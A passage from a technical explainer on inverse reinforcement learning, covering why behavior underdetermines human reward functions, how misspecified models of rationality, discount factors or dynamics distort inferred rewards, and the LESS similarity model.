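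The degenerate pairs are simple because they need little more than a program for π. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into a planner that ignores its input, or into a reward function that checks whether an action matches π. The greedy planner only has to pick the action with the highest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann count a programming language as reasonable if these conversions, and the reversal of both signs in any pair, never lengthen the shortest program by more than a small constant c. How small c must be is a matter of intuition.

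Suppose the simplest compatible pair has a program of a million bits and c is 100. Then each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,100 bits, whichever pair is the simplest. For the same reason, the programs for the true pair and its reversal differ in length by at most 100 bits.

### The part that remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. They use "sensible" to mean "compatible with human judgments about rationality" because they can't define it formally. A formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

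One of their three arguments for this claim is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail about errors, while the degenerate pairs contain none. In the pricing experiments, social security numbers influenced what students would pay. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of that effect for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that this detail goes beyond what is in π, because people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it. Philosophers and economists have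 also long looked for a simple way to infer from behavior what people want, and have not found one.

A critic can accept the theorems and still doubt the conjecture. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is human behavior. If Nora's brain contains something like wants and something like planning, the shortest program for her behavior may include both. The degenerate pairs, which have to include a program for π, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Similarly, physicists could describe the history of the universe with no initial conditions and a single law that lists every event, but they still look for simple laws.

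The objection weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't deal with the reversed pair. A physicist could also put one minus sign into the laws and another into the initial conditions without harm, because the predictions would stay the same. But for a machine that acts on Nora's reward function, the sign determines whether it helps her or works against her. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of ten bits would favor one sign by about a thousand to one. No one has given a reason to expect the right sign to have the shorter program.

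### Other ways to measure simplicity

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. But the designer would already need to know which pair is sensible, so the answer would come from the designer rather than from a preference for short programs.

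Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much either. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as π itself. The greedy pair looks slower, because its planner has to run π once for each available action to see which one earns the reward. But a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognize the pattern and run π only once. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That requirement would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

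Rohin Shah, who introduced a later post by Armstrong about the result, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine-learning engineers use, though he thought those would probably fail too.

A reader of the same post proposed using everyday examples to exclude the bad accounts. That morning the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems enough to reject any account on which they wanted to be stabbed or didn't care. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that many wrong ones are simpler than the right one. By the time the examples had excluded them all, someone would in effect have written the right one by hand. The reader still thought that a few simple constraints and a large dataset might be enough, and neither of them could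 show how many examples it would take.

Another reader suggested requiring a simple reward function and a planner that maximizes it well, but noticed that this approach tends to find intermediate goals. For example, Nora may be good at earning money but want it mostly for what it buys.

### How people manage it

People seem to separate wants from errors every day. A friend who sees Nora eat her cake and sigh has a fair idea of what she wants, and Nora would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorems apply to people too. If people's judgments about one another agree, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. These normative assumptions distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy.

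In a 2020 talk, Armstrong gave the example of a programmer building a clickbait filter. When the filter removes something it shouldn't, the programmer calls this a bug and patches it. But the removal is a bug only by the programmer's own values, and the patch works because people's values tend to be similar.

This reply explains the friend's success without contradicting the theorems. It is also mildly encouraging, because it means the missing information exists in people's heads. That information may be hard to extract, since people can't write programs for many things they find easy, such as social skills.

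### Words and brains

Asking Nora what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because π covers everything she does, including talking. Under the greedy account, she wants to eat the cake and afterwards wants to say "I shouldn't have". Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which no one should take literally. The problem remains even if we add the policies of everyone alive and all the psychology papers they have written, because a system could predict every sentence of a paper on biases without treating any of them as information about biases.

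Examining a person's internal reasoning provides information beyond their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Her call fits two reward functions, one the exact negative of the other.

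They then write two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would show whether Alice is trying to win or lose, as long as the variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents that, but neurons have no such labels.

Sometimes even fully understanding an agent's program isn't enough to tell what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that does essentially nothing but press one of two buttons, switching to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. The agent may want to press its original button, in which case the outsider is forcing it to stop; it may want to press the other one, in which case the outsider is freeing it from a constraint; or the outsider may be changing which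 button it enjoys.

A brain has far more structure than this agent, and that structure should rule out more interpretations. At the 2020 talk, Daniel Filan asked whether "preference" should mean more than just anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that it should, and said that even loose assumptions about how knowledge and preferences lead to action rule out a huge number of possibilities, though not nearly enough.

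### Armstrong's candidate assumptions

Armstrong has considered assuming that people's statements of regret are accurate. If Nora says after every dessert that she should have skipped it, this assumption rules out the indifferent, greedy and reversed accounts in the table, since all of them make dessert at least as good as skipping it. The anti-greedy account remains possible because it ranks skipping dessert above eating it. But it also implies that she should regret everything else she does, so it is wrong if her silence about her other choices accurately reflects a lack of regret.

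Regret isn't always accurate, though. A guest who says "I really shouldn't" may only be polite, and some people, like Joe in the cafeteria, might regret either choice. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers using everything people say about their values. Since people lie and are biased about themselves, a system would need to know which statements to discount. A database of labeled lies wouldn't solve this, because it would just be more human statements. He thinks a definition of human values built this way would be somewhat useful but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

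Armstrong then considers what makes people call something a bias. In his view, rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't affect a decision. Almost everyone agrees that it is a bias to offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. But people might also offer more because the seller complimented them, or less because the seller insulted them, and they might know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The effect on the price could be the same in each case, but Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the broadcast insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something in between.

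He therefore suggests training a system to recognize people's emotions and the stories they tell about themselves before letting it interpret what they say. He admits that the training labels would also be human answers, but he expects this approach to be more stable. A commenter noted that a classic test of irrationality has a similar gap. Someone who pays for a series of trades that leaves them where they started seems to be wasting money, but they aren't if they enjoy trading.

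No one knows how many such assumptions a system would need. Armstrong hopes that a few labeled examples of biases and preferences would let a system use the psychology literature, and that the rest would then be easy. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, while hindsight bias is quite different, so a system that learned from one kind of bias might misclassify others. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories are unclear.

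Developments since 2020 favor the optimistic scenario, at least in familiar cases. Chatbots can now explain the psychology literature and readily call anchoring a bias. But they learned to do so from people's writing and ratings, which already contained the normative assumptions.

In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose Nora eats cake but approves when an assistant doesn't order it. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must be due to bias. Martin expected this comparison to reduce the number of labels a system needs, and it might. But treating her preferences as the same is a normative assumption, and the difference doesn't show whether her eating or her approval is biased.

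### When the error model matters

A system that only has to predict or imitate people doesn't need to separate what they want from how they err. Christiano was concerned with systems that have to make better decisions than people do. A perfectly accurate model of Nora reproduces her choices, including how much cake she eats. To improve on those choices, a system needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behavior to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing an error model, because it measures only how well a model predicts Nora's decisions, whether they are good or bad.

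He doubts that science will supply the missing standard. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing may be something like reproductive success, which people don't want a machine to pursue for them. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

Christiano is more optimistic about narrow domains, where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. If a driver takes a wrong turn on the way somewhere, almost everyone, including the driver, would call it a mistake. Christiano doubts that the same approach will work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread well beyond any simple domain.

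## How far does behavior fix a reward function, and how much does a wrong model distort it?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that behavior rules out no reward function, applies when the planner is unknown. IRL researchers assume a model of the planner, usually optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy, so they can calculate how much unlimited data would reveal about the reward function. They largely agree about what happens when the model is exactly right, but disagree about whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one.

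### Two borrowers

A lender offers Iris and Omar 95 coins now in return for 100 coins next month. Iris doesn't care about coins, while Omar values each coin at 1. Both value avoiding the paperwork at 1, and both discount by a factor of 0.95 a month. Leaving the paperwork aside, the loan is worth 0 to Iris and 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0 to Omar. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each declines the loan 73% of the time, so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data about this loan.

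Their reward functions differ by what researchers call *potential shaping*. A potential Φ is any rule that gives each state a number. Shaping changes the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the state of owing money has a potential of 100 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.95 × 100 = 95 to the reward for borrowing and subtracts 100 from the reward for repaying. This turns Iris's reward function into Omar's. Along any path, shaping adds each later state's potential at one step and subtracts it at the next, and the two amounts are equal after discounting, so they cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains. Since every policy starts in that state, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

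Behavior also can't reveal *redistribution over next states*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a bus is on time half the time. A reward of 4 for being on time and 0 for being late has the same average as a reward of 2 either way, so someone who maximizes expected reward will behave the same way in both cases. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward because they don't affect the average.

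Skalse and Abate prove that, under Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. Neither change affects how policies rank. With a correct model and unlimited data, a machine therefore learns everything it needs to act in the environment where it observed the person.

Assuming that people act optimally leaves much more of the reward function undetermined. If Iris never borrows, her choices show that declining is better, but declining could be better by 1 or by 1,000. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this ambiguity in their 2000 paper, which formally introduced IRL. According to Skalse and Abate, optimal behavior is certain to reveal the full ranking of policies only in an environment with one state and two actions. It reveals the optimal policies only if the person sometimes takes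 every action that is equally good. Otherwise, no one can tell whether an unused action is worse or just as good.

### A longer loan

An ambiguity that does no harm in one environment can matter in another. Suppose the lender now gives borrowers two months to repay. For Omar, the loan is worth 95 − 0.95² × 100 = 4.75, so he will usually take it, while Iris will usually still decline. A machine that inferred Iris's reward function from behavior with the one-month loan would decline the two-month loan on Omar's behalf.

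Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects all the standard behavioral models. None of them can guarantee a useful reward function after even a tiny change in the discount factor or the environment's *dynamics* (the probabilities with which actions lead to states). This is true even if the model was correct. In the worst case, the learned reward ranks policies in nearly the opposite order from the true reward. Changing the starting state does not cause this problem.

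But anyone who watches both borrowers respond to both loans can tell who cares about coins. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this for agents who maximize reward plus entropy. Demonstrations of the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine it up to a constant.

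*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing one expert leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward function, or 100 numbers for a grid of 100 squares. This is because, for any long-run values assigned to the states, some reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. A second expert with the same rewards but different dynamics and a different discount factor can supply the missing information. In practice, it may be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in their patience or circumstances.

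### People who are still learning

These results assume that the person has settled into a fixed way of choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer tries to infer the rewards from the fan's choices alone.

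One option is to assume only that the fan has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the total reward they miss, compared with always picking their best genre, grows more slowly than the number of films. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fan misses at most √T in total over T films, they miss at most 100 over 10,000 films, or 0.01 per film on average.

An observer can then learn what the fan likes best. If the observer always predicts that the last genre the fan chose is worth 1 and every other genre is worth 0, picking films by those predictions will miss out on at most 1 more in total value than the fan's own choices do.

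The observer learns little else. For example, someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that for every method of inferring the full reward function, there is some learner for whom the error never shrinks.

The observer can do better by assuming that the fan is Boltzmann-rational and acts on estimates of each genre's value that gradually become accurate. The observer then counts how often the fan picks each genre and takes the logarithms of those frequencies. With β = 1, a fan who picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10% values thrillers about 0.7 (ln 2) more than comedies and 1.8 (ln 6) more than documentaries.

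If the fan's own errors add up to about √T over T films, the observer's errors add up only slightly faster. With 100 times as many films, the observer's average error is then roughly ten times smaller. The bound on the observer's errors is looser if the fan rarely picks one of the genres.

The extra information comes from the assumption about mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational fan who occasionally watches a documentary reveals how much worse documentaries are than thrillers, whereas a fan with no regret may watch documentaries in any pattern, as long as they do so rarely enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality describes limited human reasoning poorly, because following it perfectly would require an exact estimate of what every action is worth. The observer's precise answers therefore depend on a model that is probably wrong.

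### Which wrong models are harmless

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which mismatches between the assumed model and people's actual behavior are harmless under two standards. The looser standard requires the learned reward function to give the right optimal policies, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies correctly.

| Model the researcher assumes | True behavior that still gives the right optimal policies | True behavior that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
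|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only what the model assumes | None, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Boltzmann rationality with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Maximal causal entropy with any weight α |

The result for optimality follows almost by definition. An algorithm that assumes optimality looks for a reward function under which the observed actions are exactly the best ones. That reward function has the right optimal policies only if the person's actions were the best ones, in which case the model was correct.

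Boltzmann rationality does much better on the looser standard. In the earlier example of someone who chooses films carelessly and medicines carefully, a researcher who assumes a single β still identifies the better film and the better medicine. But the researcher can misrank two policies if one picks the better film and the worse medicine and the other does the reverse.

Assuming one standard model when the other is true can also cause errors. Suppose someone can eat at home, which is worth 1, or spend one step walking to a food court with ten stalls, each worth 0.5. They maximize reward plus entropy, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. Having ten equally good options adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the value of being at the food court, so going there is worth about 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.5, and they go 82% of the time. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the food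 court has the higher reward, although by the person's reward function it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and home is worth 1.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies if the researcher has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought this might result from their all-or-nothing standards. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

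Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tested this expectation and found it was wrong. They used a STARC distance, which compares reward functions after removing differences due to shaping, redistribution or scale. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 when only one of them is indifferent between all policies. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is the distance a machine would get by concluding that the person has no preferences.

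The two borrowers show why. Suppose the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when Iris and Omar both use 0.95. Because the two behave identically, the algorithm learns the same thing about both. But at 0.90, the loan is worth 95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5 under Omar's reward function and 0 under Iris's, while declining is worth 1 under both. Borrowing is therefore better than declining under Omar's reward function and worse under Iris's, so what the algorithm learns must be wrong about at least one of them.

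If shaping cancels at a discount factor of 0.95 but the researcher assumes 0.90, 0.05 times the potential is left over. A potential of 100 therefore adds 5 to rewards of size 1. A smaller error in the discount factor can add just as much if the potential is larger. For example, if the researcher assumes 0.949, a potential of 5,000 also adds 5.

Comparing the reward functions at the correct discount factor of 0.95 doesn't help, because an algorithm that assumes 0.90 can't distinguish between some reward functions that differ at 0.95. For example, one person might gain 90 from borrowing and lose 100 from repaying one step later, while another loses 90 and then gains 100. Both total 0 at 0.90, but at 0.95 the totals are −5 and 5.

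The error can stay hidden for a long time. If the machine plans with the same wrong discount factor it used for learning, and in the same environment, the two mistakes cancel. With a factor of 0.90, the learned reward still fits Omar's choices, so the machine declines the one-month loan, as Omar would want. The error matters when the lender changes the terms, or when someone reads the learned reward as an account of what Omar cares about. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so researchers are unlikely to use exactly the right factor.

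### Slippery ground and near indifference

A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same problem through redistribution. In one version of an example from Skalse and Abate, a person walks on a slippery grid. When they step right, they move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for all three outcomes. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. For steps to the left, both functions give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

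The walker behaves the same way under both reward functions. But on ground that isn't slippery, it does best to go right under the first and left under the second. A researcher who doesn't know that the ground is slippery has no way to choose between them. The same problem can arise on less slippery ground if the rewards are larger. If the walker slips only 2% of the time, a reward of 99 for each diagonal has the same effect.

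Skalse and Abate also consider a behavior model that is wrong in some unspecified way but always predicts people's choices almost perfectly. If someone picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time and the model is off by 0.2 percentage points, the researcher may infer a preference for coffee. Errors this small can reverse the entire ranking of policies for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy.

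This example isn't very worrying by itself, as Skalse and Abate agree, because someone who is nearly indifferent has little to lose. But a split of 50.1 to 49.9 could also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses almost at random, since the data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. Considering only reward functions above a minimum size doesn't help, because a large reward function, like Omar's 95 and −100, may consist almost entirely of shaping, with a tiny preference on top that determines what the person does.

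### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether researchers can expect better inferences as their models of people improve. They represent the reward function with a list of parameters θ and measure error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. To compare the assumed model with the person's real behavior, they use the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical.

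Their first theorem is as strong a negative result as any in Skalse and Abate. It covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes and who would be likely to produce that dataset, but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

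In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 tend to prefer high numbers, and people with θ near 0 tend to prefer low ones. From a single choice of 0.9, the researcher infers a θ near 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 give numbers extremely close to 0.9 a billion times their normal weight. If this band is a trillionth wide, these people still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so their overall behavior looks almost normal. Yet they are far more likely than anyone else to have picked 0.9.

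Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data and leave almost identical actions alone. To rule them out, they assume *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward everywhere as θ changes, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a reward increases can't become more likely again as that reward increases further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

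Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually encounters. If researchers halve the divergence, they halve the bound.

The bound is more useful when c is larger. Suppose a person makes a single choice between two options with β = 1, where θ is the reward gap and p is the probability of picking the first option. The curvature is then p(1 − p). If the allowed reward gaps keep p between 0.27 and 0.73, c is about 0.2 and the bound is about 10 times the divergence. If they let p range from 0.01 to 0.99, c is about 0.01 and the bound is about 200 times the divergence.

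Hong and colleagues also derive a bound for people who discount too steeply. If the model uses a discount factor γ₁ and the person uses γ₂,

KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound is 100. That is more than the largest divergence possible with rewards of that size, so the bound is true but uninformative. With factors of 0.95 and 0.949, it is about 3.9. The bound shrinks with the error, as Hong and colleagues say, but it becomes informative only when the assumed factor is extremely accurate.

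### Grids, lava and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. The first set uses three small grids. In each, a simulated person can head for a distant goal, whose reward the algorithm must infer, or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Some squares contain lava that traps anyone who steps on them, and each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The algorithm assumes that the person is noisily optimal and knows all this.

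Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping. They headed for the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe, which makes the goal look more valuable than it is. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and preferred the waypoint, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. As Hong and colleagues gradually increased each bias from zero, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than in proportion to the divergence on all three grids, and small divergences never produced large errors. On one grid, the error grew especially fast as beliefs about slipping became less accurate, but so did the divergence.

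The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's horizontal position, a number between 0 and 1, from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much thrust they needed, and others had not finished training. The results resembled those on the grids.

The researchers collected flights by 10 people with simplified controls and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The researchers then tried a series of behavior models, starting with a nearly optimal pilot and mixing in increasing amounts of the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation policy's share rose.

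Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model gives the correct answer, so the error was bound to vanish once the model matched the human policy completely. They found that it falls gradually as the model approaches that match, which is useful evidence for anyone who can improve a model only a little at a time. But in every experiment the algorithm had to infer a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad. Iris and Omar differ in two numbers, the reward for borrowing and the reward for repaying, and they are indistinguishable only because those two differences cancel.

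### Why the two groups disagree

The two sets of theorems are compatible, and most of their apparent disagreement comes from this kind of cancellation. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one value of θ fits the data best, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. Strong log-concavity includes the same assumption, since it requires the fit to get worse as θ moves away from the best value. But moving from Iris's reward function to Omar's leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the linear bound never applies to a set of reward functions that includes both. Skalse and Abate use such pairs to prove that a wrong discount factor is dangerous.

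Skalse and Abate object that a unique best answer is rare in real problems, and that Hong and colleagues do little to establish when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

The groups also measure error differently. Suppose the true values of two options are 1 and 0, and the algorithm infers 10 and 0. The distance between the two pairs is 9, but a machine would make the same choice with either pair. If the true values are 0.01 and 0 and the algorithm infers 0 and 0.01, the distance is only about 0.014, but the machine would choose the wrong option. A STARC distance is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

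This seems a clear advantage for STARC distances. Hong and colleagues admit that their measure is imperfect, but they explain that they didn't measure performance instead because researchers infer rewards partly for machines to use in new environments, and some environments will magnify even a small disagreement. No one can say how large the damage could be without knowing where a machine will use the reward.

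Skalse and Abate count a model as unsafe if it fails for even one pair of reward functions, whereas the linear bound of Hong and colleagues is an average over possible datasets and over the situations a person encounters. Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem, like Skalse and Abate's, shows that a nearly correct model guarantees nothing by itself. Neither group measured how often bad cases occur among people's real reward functions. The experiments suggest that bad cases are rare when the reward has one well-chosen unknown. They provide little evidence about a large neural network, which can represent a very wide range of reward functions, including many that differ only by shaping.

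### Ruling out reward functions in advance

Researchers could try to exclude the dangerous pairs of reward functions. Skalse and Abate consider an extreme case in which each reward function rewards only one transition between states and gives 0 for everything else. No two of these functions differ by shaping, and the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so assuming the wrong discount factor may do no harm.

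More common restrictions help less. Many researchers let rewards depend only on the current state and action and not on where the action leads. This appears to exclude shaping, since the formula for shaping mentions the next state. But averaging over the possible next states gives

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

which depends only on the state and action and has the same effect.

Another possibility is to limit the size of rewards. If no reward can be larger than 1, shaping can add at most 0.95 to borrowing and take at most 1 from repaying. An error of 0.05 in the discount factor then shifts the total by at most 0.05, which is too little to reverse a preference worth 1 but enough to reverse one worth 0.04. The limit offers less protection in longer tasks, where potentials can build up over many steps to as much as 20 at this discount factor.

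Researchers can also use what they know about which reward functions are likely. If 95% of people have reward functions in some restricted set, and the algorithm searches only that set, any guarantee that holds within it holds for at least 95% of people. Skalse and Abate suggest using sets of simple reward functions, but note that the true reward function has to be in the set.

Iris's reward function is about as simple as one can be, with 1 for declining the loan and 0 for everything else. An algorithm that allows only one rewarded transition would learn this reward function, or an equivalent one, from either borrower. The result would be correct for Iris whatever discount factor the algorithm assumed. It would fit Omar's choices just as well, but it would imply that he doesn't care about money.

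## What happens when systematic behavior is treated as random noise?

Boltzmann rationality allows for only random mistakes. These largely cancel out as data accumulate, but habits, biases and other systematic departures from optimal behavior don't. An algorithm with no other way to account for these departures will attribute them to the person's reward function.

### What the formula assumes about errors

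The formula goes back to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is available. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, explain, each option then has a desirability v, and

P(A) = v(A) / Σ v(B), summing over all available options B.

If an option's desirability is the exponential of its reward, this is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

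Economists derive the same formula from a *random utility model*, in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and people choose the option with the highest total. The formula follows if the random parts are independent and have a type I extreme value distribution. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden made this model, known as the *logit* model, a standard tool for predicting choices such as how people travel to work. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) note in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that economists also call it the Luce model and typically interpret its precision parameter, the equivalent of β, as a measure of rationality.

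Under this formula, people err less often when the gap in value is larger. With β = 1, someone picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if it is worse by 1, 12% if it is worse by 2, and 2% if it is worse by 4. The evidence for this general pattern is strong. People judge which of two lights is brighter, or which of two sounds is louder, more accurately when the difference is larger, and *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes this as one of the most robust findings in psychology. The pattern also holds for matters of taste, such as favorite colors, and for choices between gambles.

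The formula also treats errors as independent from one choice to the next, which is less plausible. Suppose the fast road is better for a commuter by 1, but he takes the slow road out of habit on 20 working days in a row. With β = 1, each slow trip is about 2.7 times as likely if the slow road is better by 1 as if the fast road is. Because the model treats the trips as independent, it multiplies these ratios, which makes the 20 trips nearly 500 million times as likely under the wrong explanation as under the right one. If the model allowed for habits, the 20 trips might be little more evidence than a single trip.

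Finally, the formula doesn't account for how similar the options are. This matters little when someone chooses among a bus, a car and a bicycle, but a great deal when the options are paths through space.

### A second route on the left

A hiker who often comes to the same fork goes left half the time and right half the time. A researcher lists one route on the right and two on the left, which differ only in which side of a tree they pass. If r is the reward for going right and l is the reward for either left route, the model requires

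P(right) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + 2·exp(l)) = 1/2.

So exp(r − l) = 2, and r − l = ln 2, or about 0.69. The model assigns the right route a higher reward because, if all three routes were equally good, it would predict that the hiker goes left two thirds of the time. If the researcher had listed 20 variants of the left route, the inferred gap would have been about 3.

The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out this problem in 1960, and choice theorists later proposed models that group similar options together. Bobu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially common in robotics. A robot arm can move a cup across a table along infinitely many paths, most of them nearly identical to many others. A path through a narrow gap between obstacles has fewer similar alternatives. A robot that uses a Boltzmann model learns too much from a demonstration of a path like that, and too little from a demonstration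 of a path with many similar alternatives, because those alternatives could have served equally well.

Their remedy, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) is proportional to exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other), summing over all paths, including itself.

Here, s is a similarity score that is highest for paths with identical features and falls as their features diverge. Each of the hiker's left routes matches two routes, itself and the other left route, so each gets half the weight. The two halves add up to exp(l), and the model infers that the hiker has no preference.

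To test this, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them chose the left one. The other group, of 37 people, saw two more good paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, Boltzmann rationality predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts no change from 47.5%. Fifteen people, or 41%, went left.

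The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. It is decent evidence against Boltzmann rationality but weaker evidence for LESS, because 37 people are too few to distinguish 41% from 47.5%. A researcher who fitted the Boltzmann model to the second group would also have inferred a reward about 0.7 higher for the left than for the right, although the first group leaned slightly to the right.

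Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. No one can list every path an arm might take, so researchers compare a demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. On the laptop task, with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, the preferences LESS inferred from one person's demonstration varied less from sample to sample than the Boltzmann model's. With 300 or 1,000 paths, the two models did not differ significantly. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suspect that a few isolated demonstrations dominated the Boltzmann model's result, and they don't know which model was more accurate.

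LESS also requires the researcher to specify which features people use to judge whether two paths are similar. If the researcher leaves out a difference that people notice, people may treat two paths as separate options while the model counts them as duplicates.

Other researchers have modeled particular errors directly. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by learning people's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to their actions. They also cite Chan and colleagues, who found in 2021 that someone's behavior can be more informative than an optimal expert's if we know the type of irrationality. For example, a person who sets out across icy ground shows that they value the destination enough to take the risk. If we know that they exaggerate the risk, we can infer that they value the destination even more.

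### A cautious person who seems to gamble

Economists have measured what happens when researchers add the wrong kind of noise to a model of risk. Apesteguia and Ballester consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard utility function for money,

u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω),
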